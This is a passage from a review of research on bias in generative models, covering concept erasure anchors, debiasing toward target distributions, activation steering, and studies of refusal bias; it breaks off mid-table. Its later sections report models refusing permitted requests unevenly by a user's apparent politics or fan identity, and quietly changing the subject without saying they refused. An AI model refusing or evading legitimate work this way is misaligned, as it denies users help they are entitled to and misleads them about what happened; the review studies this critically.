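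| Anchor | Exposed parts found | Of these, armpits, bellies and feet | FID on ordinary prompts (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 647 | 311 | – |
| Empty prompt | 265 | 129 | 40.9 |
| "A person wearing clothes" | 75 | 33 | 25.8 |
| Gardener | 15 | 6 | 31.6 |

The detector counts armpits and feet, so someone in a sleeveless top and sandals adds to the total. Using the gardener as the anchor gave 60 fewer detections than using the generic clothed person, and 27 of those 60 were armpits, bellies and feet. Long sleeves lower the count, but that is weak evidence that the extra cover was needed. The gardener did more damage to ordinary pictures, though. With MACE as the editor, switching from the clothed person to the gardener also cut detections from 80 to 33 and raised the FID from 9.2 to 14.3.

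Zhang and colleagues measured nudity, image quality and how well the images matched the prompt. They didn't record who was in the pictures, what work those people were doing or whether the edit changed what swimmers wore.

### Does erasure change who appears?

In EMMA, Wei and colleagues examined the people depicted in generated images. EMMA covers 206 concepts across objects, celebrities, art styles, unsafe content and logos, and compares five erasure methods. Four of them, Concept Ablation, ESD, UCE and MACE, edit Stable Diffusion 1.4. The fifth, Forget-Me-Not, edits version 2.1 and makes the model ignore the erased word without using an anchor.

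To measure bias, Wei and colleagues generated pictures from matching prompts, such as "A person walking down a street while holding an umbrella" and the same sentence with "a man" or "a woman". Their bias score is

*B* = (1/*N*) Σ [sim(neutral, reference) − sim(neutral, other)]

where "sim" is the similarity between two pictures, and *N* is the number of comparisons. The reference group is men for sex and White people for ethnicity, because the neutral pictures resembled those groups most. A positive score means that pictures of "a person" look more like the pictures of men than like the pictures of women. It isn't a count, so a score of 0.01 can't be converted into a share of men.

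These are similarity scores after erasing unsafe content from Stable Diffusion 1.4. CLIP compares what the pictures mean, and SSIM compares their visual structure.

| Model | Towards men (CLIP) | Towards men (SSIM) | White over Black (CLIP) | White over Asian (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.005 | 0.051 | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.011 | 0.062 | 0.032 | 0.026 |
| ESD | 0.007 | 0.046 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
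| UCE | 0.006 | 0.044 | 0.029 | 0.035 |
| MACE | 0.008 | 0.054 | 0.035 | 0.022 |

All four methods raised the male-leaning CLIP score, from 0.005 to between 0.006 and 0.011. This is the benchmark's best evidence that erasing unsafe content shifts depictions towards men, but it's weak. The rises are tiny, since CLIP similarity can go up to 1, and UCE's rise could be almost entirely rounding. In the supplement's SSIM results, two of the four methods moved the other way. This doesn't refute the CLIP result, because SSIM compares patterns of light and dark and is probably a poor guide to a person's sex.

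Wei and colleagues give no error bars. Each gender score seems to rest on 15 sets of prompts with ten pictures per prompt, averaged over the erased concepts for the edited models. All the comparisons use the same score for the original model, 0.005. If that score was low by chance, most methods would appear to increase bias even if none did. Across all five domains, 15 of the 20 scores for these four methods are above 0.005, but this is weaker evidence of increased bias than it seems because they are all compared with that one score.

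The paper's ethnicity scores contradict its claim that ESD "consistently amplifies both gender and ethnic bias". The gender part of the claim matches the CLIP scores, which rose in every domain. But of ESD's 20 ethnicity scores (two groups in five domains, each scored with two similarity measures), 17 are lower than the original model's and three are equal to it, so by the paper's own formula ESD reduced ethnic bias or left it unchanged.

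The supplement also suggests that longer fine-tuning shifts bias more, but the gender scores for unsafe content don't follow that pattern. ESD used the most training steps (200) and changed the CLIP score by 0.002, while MACE used 50 steps and changed it by 0.003. Forget-Me-Not used only 35 steps and changed the score most, from 0.009 to −0.002, though it started from a different model.

Averages this small can hide visible changes in individual images. In one example, Wei and colleagues used ESD to erase "clock" and then prompted the model for two people riding an elephant. The riders looked more like the men generated from the matching prompt than like the women. One prompt can't show how often this happens.

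The damage to neighbouring concepts is much clearer. For each unsafe category, Wei and colleagues also tested harmless concepts that look similar, such as "intimacy" for "sexual". The original model produced these successfully 63.1% of the time, compared with 48.0% after editing with ESD and 61.9% after editing with UCE. Both methods used a blank as the anchor for unsafe content, so the anchor alone doesn't determine the side effects.

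EMMA never changes the anchor while keeping the method fixed, so it doesn't show how much the anchor contributes to these results. Zhang and colleagues did that but didn't measure who appeared in the images. An experiment that did both would show whether "a person wearing clothes" produces more men, or more White people, than an empty prompt does.

### Letting software choose the anchor

Choosing an anchor by hand is slow when there are hundreds of concepts to erase, and the wrong choice can make the edit fail. Zhang and colleagues tried nine anchors for "cat" and scored how closely the results still matched the word "cat". The score was 21.0 with "dog" as the anchor and between 27.6 and 28.9 with the others, which included "pet", "lynx" and "sky". For the cartoon character Pikachu, "sky" worked best. Several groups have therefore automated the choice, each using its own criteria for the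 best anchor.

For Bui and colleagues, the best substitute is the one that does the least damage to other concepts. They erased one concept from each of five groups, such as dogs and vehicles, and tried seven substitutes for each. A synonym did the least damage but left the concept in place. An empty prompt and an unrelated concept harmed closely related concepts about equally. Substituting a similar but distinct concept worked best, such as replacing the English springer with the Clumber spaniel, another breed of dog.

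Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure, looks for such neighbours during training:

min over the model, max over the anchor: ‖ε′(erased) − ε(anchor)‖² + λ‖ε′(anchor) − ε(anchor)‖²

At each step, the software looks for the anchor that makes this sum largest, then adjusts the model to reduce the sum. The first term is large only if the model still treats the anchor differently from the erased concept, which rules out synonyms. The second term is large when the edit disturbs the anchor, which usually happens to concepts closely related to the erased one. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms.

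For "nudity", the search passed through "Model", "Drawing" and "Toy". These fit the objective because they are related to nudity but less closely tied to breasts and genitals. The objective does not measure whether a toy is a sensible answer to the user's request. The anchors were also strongly associated with feet, and the edited model kept producing bare feet while removing more sensitive body parts. Bui and colleagues present this as an advantage, although every bare foot counts against the method in Zhang and colleagues' test.

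The search can only find substitutes that are on its word list. When the list was ImageNet's 1,000 object names, the erased object was missing from a classifier's top five guesses for 93.5% of pictures. With a list written by ChatGPT, the figure was 41.8%. That list included "Chapel", "Altar room" and "Shrine" as substitutes for "Church", so the model still produced recognisable churches.

Zhang and colleagues' method, SELECT, starts by asking a language model for "sibling exclusive concepts", which belong to the same category as the target but exclude it, as "dog" does for "cat". It then ranks the candidates in two stages:

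- The first stage uses BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, to check whether the candidate calls up the same associations as the target. It divides the probability of a related word after the candidate by its probability after the target, and a low ratio is better. For "car", "train" scores 0.27 and "truck" 1.34.
- The second stage puts the candidate into the target's prompts and divides the original prompt's perplexity by the new one's. A high ratio means that the new sentence reads naturally.

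"Best" here means an anchor that evokes different things from the erased concept but fits the same sentences. The test for fit favours whatever is common in the language model's training text, so an unusual but reasonable substitute would score badly.

The candidates reflect more obvious judgements. For "hate", the published list has kindness, friendship and peace. For "alcohol" it has juice, water, tea and coffee, and for "smoking" it includes blowing bubbles. For "nudity", the researchers told the language model to suggest people who are "maximally clothed and professional", and gave "a gardener in overalls and long sleeves" as an example of a good answer. SELECT ended up choosing the researchers' own example as the anchor.

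For celebrities, the instructions require a substitute with the same profession and gender but don't mention race. Lupita Nyong'o appears at least a dozen times among the substitutes for about 100 people, few of whom are Black women. Requests for many other actresses therefore steer the model towards her likeness, though nothing suggests that anyone intended this. Idris Elba and Jake Gyllenhaal appear both among the people to erase and among the substitutes for others. Replacing one real person with another defeats the purpose if the aim is to protect people from having their likeness used.

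*REVISION* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) edits the finished picture and leaves the image model unchanged. A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input, checks the picture against a written policy. For each violation, it describes what is there and a safe replacement, and gives the coordinates of a box around the area. An editing program then makes the change inside the box. For example, the system replaces "naked woman" with "clothed woman", Donald Trump with "politician" and Iron Man with "random robot". DALL·E 3 replaced public figures in much the same way, but by rewriting the prompt.

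In ReVision, the vision-language model writes a substitute without searching for the best one, though a provider can impose its own replacement policy instead. One of the main scores measures how much closer the picture has moved to the safe description and away from the unsafe one. The safe description comes from the same step that chose the replacement, so "a clothed woman" and "a woman in a ski suit" could both score well. The score therefore measures whether the edit followed the instruction, but not whether the replacement was a good choice. The box limits side effects, and in pictures with several people or objects it cut the measured change to the background to about a third of what the same editor caused without it (0.058 against 0.166).

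### Replacing patterns in text

*TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to chat models. The method edits the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for each token, while the model writes a response.

TRACE first sorts activations from training responses into 800 recurring patterns. It calls a pattern harmful if the responses containing it were labelled harmful more often than average, and benign otherwise. "Benign" is therefore a statistical association with safe responses, and nobody has to have read the pattern and approved it. Each harmful pattern *h* is then paired with the benign pattern *b* whose average activation, μ, is closest:

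*b*(*h*) = the benign *b* that minimises ‖μ_h − μ_b‖

When a new token's activation matches a harmful pattern, TRACE turns the activation partway towards the direction from the harmful average to the benign one. It turns the activation further when the pattern is more harmful. The model then predicts the next token from the altered activation.

The method records the harmful pattern and its substitute at every edit, which could make it useful for audits. To make the records readable, Garg and colleagues had another language model name the patterns afterwards. The table paraphrases the named pairs found in harmful responses from Qwen3-8B, a small open model:

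| Harmful pattern | Substitute | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Guides to cyberattacks and exploiting data | Refusing to give information | 30 |
| Instructions for harmful activities | Pointing to outside legal or professional help | 29 |
| Guides to illicit or harmful activities | Citing outside sources and regulations | 27 |
| Deceptive use of invented or hypothetical situations | Refusing harmful requests | 22 |
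| Harmful content presented as a story | Refusing harmful requests | 22 |

The substitutes are refusals and referrals to some authority, which may partly reflect the training data. Garg and colleagues used equal numbers of harmful responses, refusals and other safe responses, so half of the safe examples were refusals. With fewer refusals, the nearest benign pattern to a cyberattack guide might have been an explanation of how to defend against cyberattacks.

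Most of the record is still unreadable, because both patterns had an agreed name in only 7.9% of the 462,924 edits TRACE made on the test prompts. The names also come from reading samples of text, so they don't prove what an edit did to the response.

The edits reduced the share of harmful answers from 87.3% to 30.6% among prompts that had originally produced harmful responses. On prompts with safe responses, the refusal rate rose only from 24.8% to 25.4%. A cruder method that pushes all activations towards refusal eliminated the harmful answers but made the model refuse 96.5% of the prompts with safe responses.

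Even so, TRACE edited 1,081 of the 1,441 safe responses, changing the activations for about 11% of their tokens on average. The refusal rate only counts responses with stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so it would miss edits that made an answer vaguer or made it refer the user to a lawyer.

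## Debiasing towards a chosen distribution

Concept erasure usually replaces a concept with one substitute, but debiasing a prompt such as "a doctor" requires several substitutes in set proportions, for example half women and half men. Someone has to choose these proportions, called the target distribution. Prompt rewriting can produce the chosen mix by adding words to the prompt, while the methods below steer the image model during generation or change the model itself.

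### Three ways to reach a target

Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, leave the prompt and the model alone and steer each picture during generation. At every step, the software calculates the noise to remove as

ε(*x*, ∅) + *s*[ε(*x*, prompt) − ε(*x*, ∅)] + γ

The first two terms are the standard way to make a picture follow its prompt. They start from the prediction for an empty prompt and move towards the prediction for the real one, and *s* sets how far. The added term, γ, pushes towards one description, such as "female person", and away from another, such as "male person". The software picks the direction at random for each picture, using the target proportions as the probabilities. A lookup table lists the occupations to steer, and any user can fill it in.

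The researchers tested a target of 50% women on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with about 150 occupations and 250 pictures of each. They counted anything from 46% to 54% as fair. The median occupation fell within that range both for jobs shown mostly with men in the training data and for jobs shown mostly with women, though some individual jobs missed it. "Dishwasher" was hard to steer, probably because the word also means a machine.

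UCE, the editing method that can erase a concept without training, also has a debiasing mode. It maps "doctor" to "doctor" plus an adjustable amount of each attribute:

*W*′*c* ≈ *W*(*c* + α₁*a*₁ + α₂*a*₂ + …)

The developer enters a list of attributes, *a*, and the desired share of each. The software generates test pictures, sorts them with CLIP, adjusts how much of each attribute to add (α) and repeats the edit. Once a profession is within five percentage points of its target, the software protects it from change while editing the others. The algorithm as printed by Gandikota and colleagues would add more of whichever attribute is already too common, presumably because of a sign error.

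Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, train the model further with a loss that measures the distance from the target. For a batch of *N* pictures, the loss works as follows:

1. A classifier estimates the probability that each face belongs to each group.
2. The software draws *N* group labels at random from the target distribution and assigns them to the pictures so that the pictures need to change as little as possible.
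3. Averaging over many such draws gives each picture a most likely label, *y*, and the share of draws in which it received that label, *c*.
4. The loss penalises pictures that don't match their labels, but ignores those whose share is below a threshold, *C*.

In symbols, with *h*(*y* | *x*) for the classifier's probability that picture *x* belongs to group *y*, the loss is

*L* = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*c*ᵢ ≥ *C*] · (−log *h*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ))

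where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

For sex, Shen and colleagues used batches of 24, a threshold of 0.8 and a target of 50%. The number of "woman" labels in a draw varies like the number of heads in 24 coin tosses. There are at least ten 85% of the time, which is above the threshold, but at least 11 only 73% of the time, which is below it. The loss therefore pushes the ten most female-looking faces towards "woman" and the ten least female-looking towards "man", and leaves the middle four alone. If the model had drawn 24 men, ten of them would have to change. If a face is labelled "woman", it adds 2.3 to the sum when the classifier gives it a 10% chance of being a woman's, and 0.1 when that chance is 90%.

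Two more terms keep each picture close to what the original model would have produced and keep faces realistic. People specify the target explicitly here too, but they also chose the classifier's training photographs and the 1,000 occupations used for training.

The measured reduction in the gap between the sexes depends a good deal on which occupations are tested. Gandikota and colleagues report that UCE reduced the average gap from 67 points to 22 on the 35 occupations they edited. Shen and colleagues applied UCE to its original occupations but tested it on a different list of 50, where the gap fell only from 67 points to 59. Their own method, which had not trained on any of those 50, reduced the gap to 23.

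### Choices that come before the numbers

The size of an equal share depends on how many groups a study uses, and debiasing studies divide race differently. *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses four categories, and *LightFair* (2025) uses three when it combines race with sex.

| Study | Racial categories | Equal share of each (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues | White, Black, American Indian, Native American, Asian | 20 |
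| Shen and colleagues | White/Middle Eastern/Latino, Black, Asian, Indian | 25 |
| Park and colleagues | White, Black, Asian, Indian | 25 |
| *LightFair* | White, Black, Asian | 33 |

"American Indian" and "Native American" usually refer to the same people, so the first list, read literally, would make 40% of doctors Native American and none Latino. Gandikota and colleagues judged their racial results by eye because they consider automatic classification too error-prone, but their algorithm uses CLIP to sort the test pictures.

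Shen and colleagues started with seven racial categories and merged them into four because their classifiers confused some of them. With seven equal shares, White, Middle Eastern and Latino people would together make up 43% of the pictures and Black people 14%. The merger put the first three groups into one category, so the target is now 25% for those groups combined and 25% for Black people. A model could also meet this target without depicting any Middle Eastern or Latino people.

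All these methods were tested with two sexes. Friedrich and colleagues also tried instructions for non-binary people but got unreliable results. Gandikota and colleagues worried that adding "visual features" of non-binary people would introduce new stereotypes. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that fixed categories also fail people of mixed race, and that a classifier trained on faces may marginalise people whose features are atypical of their group.

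The developer also has to decide whether to balance attributes separately or jointly. Suppose a model produces these 100 pictures of doctors:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Black | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Asian | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Indian | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Sex and race are each perfectly balanced, but there are no Black women, White men, Asian men or Indian women. Joint balance would require 12.5% for each of the eight combinations.

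Shen and colleagues trained models both ways. Their bias score is the average difference in share between pairs of groups. The highest possible score falls as the number of groups rises, so the last row gives the score of a model that always draws the same group.

| Target used in training | Sex (2 groups) | Race (4) | Sex and race (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Sex | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
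| Race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Sex and race jointly | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Highest possible score | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Balancing sex alone barely changed the combined score. Balancing race alone reduced it to 0.14. The 100 imaginary doctors would also score 0.14, even though four combinations are missing. The maximum combined score is only 0.25, so a score of 0.21 is 84% of the maximum.

Balancing sex and race separately can still work if the two vary independently, since half of each racial group would then be women. *LightFair* separately trained one add-on module for sex and another for race, then loaded both into Stable Diffusion 1.5. The model's score for combined bias across six groups fell from 0.29 to 0.14.

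Joint balancing becomes impractical as attributes are added. *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues, 2025) examines eight attributes: sex, age, ethnicity, disability, body type, clothing, emotion and surroundings. Even with two values for each, there would be 256 combinations, far more than the 48 pictures the researchers generated per prompt.

### What else changes

Changing one attribute often changes others. Shukla and colleagues used an existing method, ITI-GEN, to balance each of the eight attributes in turn for 26 occupations on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The targeted bias fell in most cases, but biases in other attributes got worse in over 29% of cases. That percentage doesn't measure the size of the changes, and some may have been due to chance.

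Their measure of these side effects compares the distance from the target before and after an intervention:

effect on *B* of balancing *A* = (distance of *B* from its target before) − (distance after)

It ranges from −1 to 1, and negative values mean that *B* got worse. For athletes, balancing ethnicity had an effect of −0.40 on the balance of the sexes, because the South Asian athletes pictured were mostly men. These estimates come from combining pictures for prompts such as "a South Asian athlete", but they correlated at 0.65 with the effects the researchers saw when they applied ITI-GEN.

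Gandikota and colleagues ran into the same problem. Men made up 50% of the people in their pictures of "a person" and 48% in those of "a black person", but 96% in those of "a native american person". If a developer edited "a person" to show Black and Native American people in equal numbers, and these ratios held, 72% of the people would be men.

When Shen and colleagues trained a model jointly on sex and race, the average share of older people also fell, from 20.2% to 14.7%, although age wasn't part of the target. The share varied widely between occupations, so the average is only a rough guide. When they added a target of 25% older people, the average was 24.8%. They applied this target within each combination of sex and race so that the model couldn't meet it by making the White women young and the Black men old.

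Some debiasing edits attach a stereotype to the group they were meant to include. Park and colleagues compared debiasing methods on the prompt "face of successful man with his house", using the same random starting points. UCE and Interpret Diffusion produced more Black and Indian men but also changed the house, and put some groups in poor or run-down housing. The pictures are examples, so they don't establish how often this happens. Park and colleagues' own method picks each race with equal probability and learns to change only the part of the picture that shows a person.

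Even if an edit changes only the person in the image, it is still undecided which features should signal the group. When Friedrich and colleagues steered "a photo of a woman" towards labels such as "Indian" and "African", hair colour, hairstyle and lip colour changed along with the shape of the face. Hairstyle and lip colour are partly matters of fashion, so the model was also adding a typical look for each group.

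Training against a classifier carries a different risk, because the model can learn to produce images that the classifier labels as intended but a person would not. When Shen and colleagues trained the image network, it sometimes produced faces that the classifier labelled as one sex and the lead author saw as the other. Skin texture also got worse. They therefore recommend training the part that interprets the prompt instead. This caused fewer such problems, though some faces and cartoons still looked less natural. These judgements are the lead author's impressions of a limited number of pictures.

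Shukla and colleagues measured quality more systematically. They used ITI-GEN to balance between two and five attributes at once, although its designers intended it for no more than three. Only 92.8% of its pictures contained a person, compared with 99% for their own method, which changes only the prompts, and its automatic quality score was also lower (0.73 against 0.82). Standard scores can miss such damage. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that one rival method had a good FID, a standard measure of image quality, but could still produce visible artifacts.

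### When identical treatment gives wrong answers

A common target for language models is to give the same answer whichever group the prompt mentions. Wang and colleagues, who wrote multiple-choice questions to test whether models recognise real group differences, reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them while ignoring group differences altogether.

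A model that ignores differences can make plain errors, such as misstating the law. American law requires men but not women to register for the draft. It also requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religious dress, so a shop that bans headwear can forbid an employee's baseball cap but generally has to accommodate a hijab.

Wang and colleagues use two scores, which they call difference awareness and contextual awareness:

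difference awareness = (real differences correctly identified) / (all questions with a real difference)

contextual awareness = (real differences correctly identified) / (those + differences claimed where there are none)

Suppose a model identifies 700 of 1,000 real differences and claims 100 that don't exist. It scores 0.70 for the share of real differences it identifies and 0.875 for the share of its claimed differences that are real. If an instruction to be unbiased reduces the correct claims to 400 and the false ones to 20, the scores become 0.40 and 0.95. The model now misses most of the real differences, but a benchmark that only penalised false claims would show an improvement.

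Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o did best on existing benchmarks, scoring at least 0.95, but they seldom scored above 0.75 on the new metrics. Both models are now old.

Four of the eight question sets concern facts and four concern values. The value questions include who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party, and whether to make a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people may reject the values behind these answers. Group-blindness can be incorrect on the factual questions, but it is a disputed position on the value questions.

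Instructions to be unbiased lowered difference awareness more on the value questions. Part of that drop may be the model following instructions, since one of them told it that taking any protected characteristic into account was illegal.

### When a group-blind instruction fails

Hiring is a better case for identical treatment, because two applicants with the same qualifications should have the same chance of an interview. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether telling a model to ignore race and sex achieves this. They gave models the same résumés with names that suggested a Black or White, male or female applicant, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias.

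With simple prompts, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero, as earlier studies had found. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. This produced gaps of up to 12 points, always in favour of Black and female applicants. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. When the prompts included Meta's details, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points.

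The cause is unclear. Removing the phrases that praise diversity from Meta's description left gaps of similar size. Earlier training against discrimination might have overcorrected the models, but the experiment can't establish that without versions from before that training.

Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap in one test, but it returned when the prompt limited them to accepting the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, and none of its written explanations mentioned race or sex. The models also favoured applicants who listed a historically Black college over those who listed a mostly White one, so removing names wasn't enough to prevent bias.

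Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' activations. For race and for sex, they found the direction, *u*, that separates the average activations for the two groups, and the midpoint, *b*, between those averages. The edit moves every activation, *v*, to the midpoint:

*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*

Here ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the activation's position along the direction. If White applicants average 3 and Black applicants average 1, the edit puts everyone at 2. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. Scores on a general knowledge test dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

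The midpoint is a substitute, much like an anchor concept. Setting the position to zero, a seemingly more neutral choice, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The midpoint depends on the two groups chosen. The edit would move an Asian applicant to the midpoint between Black and White, and the study didn't test whether that treats Asian applicants fairly.

These results support group-blindness as a standard for comparing equally qualified applicants, but they cast doubt on whether an instruction is enough to achieve it. They also don't support applying the same edit to every request. A model that can't represent sex might do worse on the question about the draft, and neither the hiring tests nor the general knowledge test was designed to detect that.

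### What an explicit target allows

Critics can fairly object that a target distribution imposes somebody's values, and many technical papers do little to justify their targets. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias* defines reducing bias as producing balanced outputs. *FairGen* (2025) calls the definition of a fair distribution "out of scope" and accepts any target.

But leaving a model unedited means accepting the mix it learned from its data, whereas people can read, dispute and replace an explicit target. Friedrich and colleagues suggest 70/30 or a country's employment figures as alternatives to 50/50, but decline to recommend any particular mix. A different method also called *FairGen* (2024) was tested with targets of 50% and 80% women. Its bias score means little unless the target is also given, because the same unedited model scored 0.424 against the first target and 0.847 against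 the second.

Shukla and colleagues found an even sharper reversal when they changed the target distribution. Varying the clothes of computer programmers in the image model Kandinsky had an effect of +0.88 on clothing bias when the target was equal shares. The effect was −0.79 when they took the target from 48 real photographs of programmers, most of whom were informally dressed.

This advantage doesn't extend to what the target leaves out. A reader who sees "25% each" can't tell that one category combines White, Middle Eastern and Latino people, or that the successful man's house has changed. The methods also differ in who can change the target. In Fair Diffusion, a user can edit the lookup table before generating the next picture. Changing the target in Shen and colleagues' method requires retraining, and training took them about 48 hours on eight high-end processors. Someone who only receives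 the finished pictures can't change the target in either method.

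## What models refuse, for whom, and in what tone

Refusal training determines which requests a model accepts, whereas debiasing changes how it answers them. Refusal training sets three defaults: which topics the model declines, whether it treats a request differently depending on the group named or the user asking, and what text the user gets instead of an answer.

### How models learn to refuse

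Developers usually start by training the model to reproduce examples of suitable responses to requests, including refusals. People then compare two responses to the same request, and a second model learns to predict which one they prefer. Developers then train the chat model to produce responses that the second model scores highly.

The people who rate the responses can end up defining harm. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) reviews how the main developers have handled this. For an early assistant, Anthropic asked annotators to pick the more helpful and less harmful response without giving them a clear list of what was unsafe. Google DeepMind wrote 23 categories of rules for its Sparrow chatbot. Anthropic later had an AI model judge responses against a "constitution", but the instructions used words such as "toxic" and "dangerous" and left the model to interpret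 them. OpenAI split its rules into yes-or-no statements, such as whether a response contains threatening language, but published only a simplified version of its policy.

OpenAI trained its reasoning models o1 and o3 with deliberative alignment, a method described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). The developer adds the relevant written policy to a request and tells a model to consult it before answering. Another model, also given the policy, discards unsafe answers. The developer then trains the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, with the policy removed from the request, so that the model learns to recall the policy by itself. This gives the policy's writers more direct influence than the raters have, though a model still has to interpret the policy.

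### Political pictures by country

Image systems also block requests. Urman and colleagues, who mainly studied clichés in rewritten prompts, found that DALL·E 3 refused 72% of the time for political prompts about mainland China, 66% for Taiwan, 52% for Ukraine (with prompts in Ukrainian) and 50% for Russia. The rate was below 17% for English-speaking countries. The researchers used only 20 political prompts per country and language and tried to get five images from each, so the percentages are probably shares of 100 intended images.

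According to the paper's main text, OpenAI's GPT-Image also blocked political prompts more often for non-Western or authoritarian places. But the appendix reports "no major skews" for that system, which refused at most 20% of prompts in any subject area. Google's Imagen blocked nothing. The evidence for a large skew therefore comes from one other system, tested in January 2025.

The filter may have reacted to international conflicts, or to the language of the prompts, which were in Chinese, Ukrainian and Russian. Running the Chinese prompts in English, and American prompts in Chinese, would help separate these two explanations. Authoritarian government doesn't explain the pattern, since Taiwan and Ukraine are democracies.

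### The same request about different groups

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, inserted the names of 41 groups, one at a time, into each of 800 requests for demeaning text and sent the resulting 32,800 requests to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one example, a model refused to write stereotypes about Mexicans but listed some about the French.

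Across the models, refusals were generally most common for transgender people, Mexicans, Jews and Muslims. They were least common for people described only as men or women, Americans, Canadians, the French and Taoists. GPT-4o was an exception on gender, where its refusal rates differed no more than chance could produce.

The paper gives significance tests, but these don't indicate how large the differences are. Its chi-square values (χ²) can be converted into Cramér's V, which runs from 0, when the group has no relation to the type of response, to 1, when the relation is as strong as possible. With three types of response (refusal, compliance with a disclaimer, and full compliance) and *n* responses, the formula is

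*V* = √(χ² / 2*n*)

| Groups compared | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 1.5 Pro, filter off | Gemini 1.5 Pro, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Nationality | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Religion | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

These figures assume 800 responses per group and 11 religious groups. The paper lists ten religious groups, but its published test implies 11. Most of the relations are modest. The two Gemini columns compare the same model with its adjustable safety filter off and with it set to block only the content most likely to be unsafe. Khorramrouz and Levy found that the filter barely changed the overall mix of responses, but the mix was more strongly related to group in every row with the filter on. The filter may have reacted more to some groups than to others, though they ran each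 test only once.

In a sample of 500 responses that people checked, 86% were refusals, so the models declined most of these requests whichever group they named. The differences are in the minority of requests that the models didn't refuse. If a developer's policy forbids all such text, the mistake was producing the list of French stereotypes, and the remedy is to refuse more. This is the opposite of over-refusal, where a model declines a request that the developer's policy allows.

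Refusals can also differ in length, so two groups with the same refusal rate can get different responses, such as an explanation for one and a single sentence for the other. When a model refused a request for every group, its refusals were on average longest for men. GPT-4o's refusals averaged 111 tokens on requests about gender and 20 on requests about nationality.

### The same request from different users

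A model can also respond differently depending on who seems to be asking. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) gave GPT-3.5 a short biography of the user at the start of each conversation, then made a sensitive request. ChatGPT wrote the biographies, five for each identity. The researchers made more than 225,000 requests.

The clearest result concerned politics. The table shows how often the model refused to argue for or propose a position:

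| Position requested | Conservative user (% refused) | Liberal user (% refused) |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 44 | 76 |
| Liberal | 68 | 40 |

Users therefore found it easier to get arguments for their own side than for the other side. That is a problem for someone preparing for a debate or trying to understand an opponent.

The model also seemed to infer politics from other details. For each persona, Li and colleagues listed the refusal rates on all the requests, *r*, and compared the list with the average lists for conservatives, *r*_C, and liberals, *r*_L:

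guardrail conservatism = correlation(*r*, *r*_C) − correlation(*r*, *r*_L)

A higher score means the model treated the persona more like a declared conservative. Older personas scored higher than younger ones, men higher than women, and White personas higher than Black ones, in line with American voting patterns. Personas who supported an American football team also tended to score higher if the team's real fans were more conservative (a correlation of 0.42). The model refused Los Angeles Chargers fans more often than Philadelphia Eagles fans on every type of request, with gaps of 5% to 10%.

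Some of the other results are less certain. GPT-3.5 refused women more often than men when they asked for dangerous or illegal information, and refused Asian Americans more often than other ethnic groups on all types of request. But two sets of biographies for the *same* race also produced significantly different refusal rates on requests for dangerous or illegal information, though not on political requests. The gap between men and women could therefore come partly from the particular biographies.

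Li and colleagues also kept only requests that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, so the gaps would be smaller across all requests. GPT-3.5 is now old, and its refusal rates may not hold for current models.

The tone varied too. When a request included no biography, the model used more stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", although it didn't refuse more often overall. Teenage personas got the fewest stock refusals, because the model tended to change the subject instead. It might answer a question about how people cheat on tests with moral advice to study diligently, without saying that it had refused.

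### Bias or a difference in risk?

Developers can reply that some of these differences are justified. Propaganda against an often attacked group may do more harm than the same text about a group few people hate. A user's age can also matter, since some information is more suitable for an adult than for a 13-year-old. If so, equal refusal rates would mean ignoring real differences in risk.

This is a serious objection to Khorramrouz and Levy's results, because they didn't measure how harmful each request was for each group. It is much weaker against Li and colleagues' political results. An argument for gun control is no more dangerous when given to a conservative than to a liberal, and whether a user supports the Chargers has no obvious bearing on risk.

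A better test would have people rate the harm that each completed text could do, without knowing whether the model had refused to write it. Researchers would then compare refusal rates between groups at the same level of harm. Suppose they got these results for 100 requests about each of two groups:

| Rated harm | Requests about group A | Refused | Requests about group B | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
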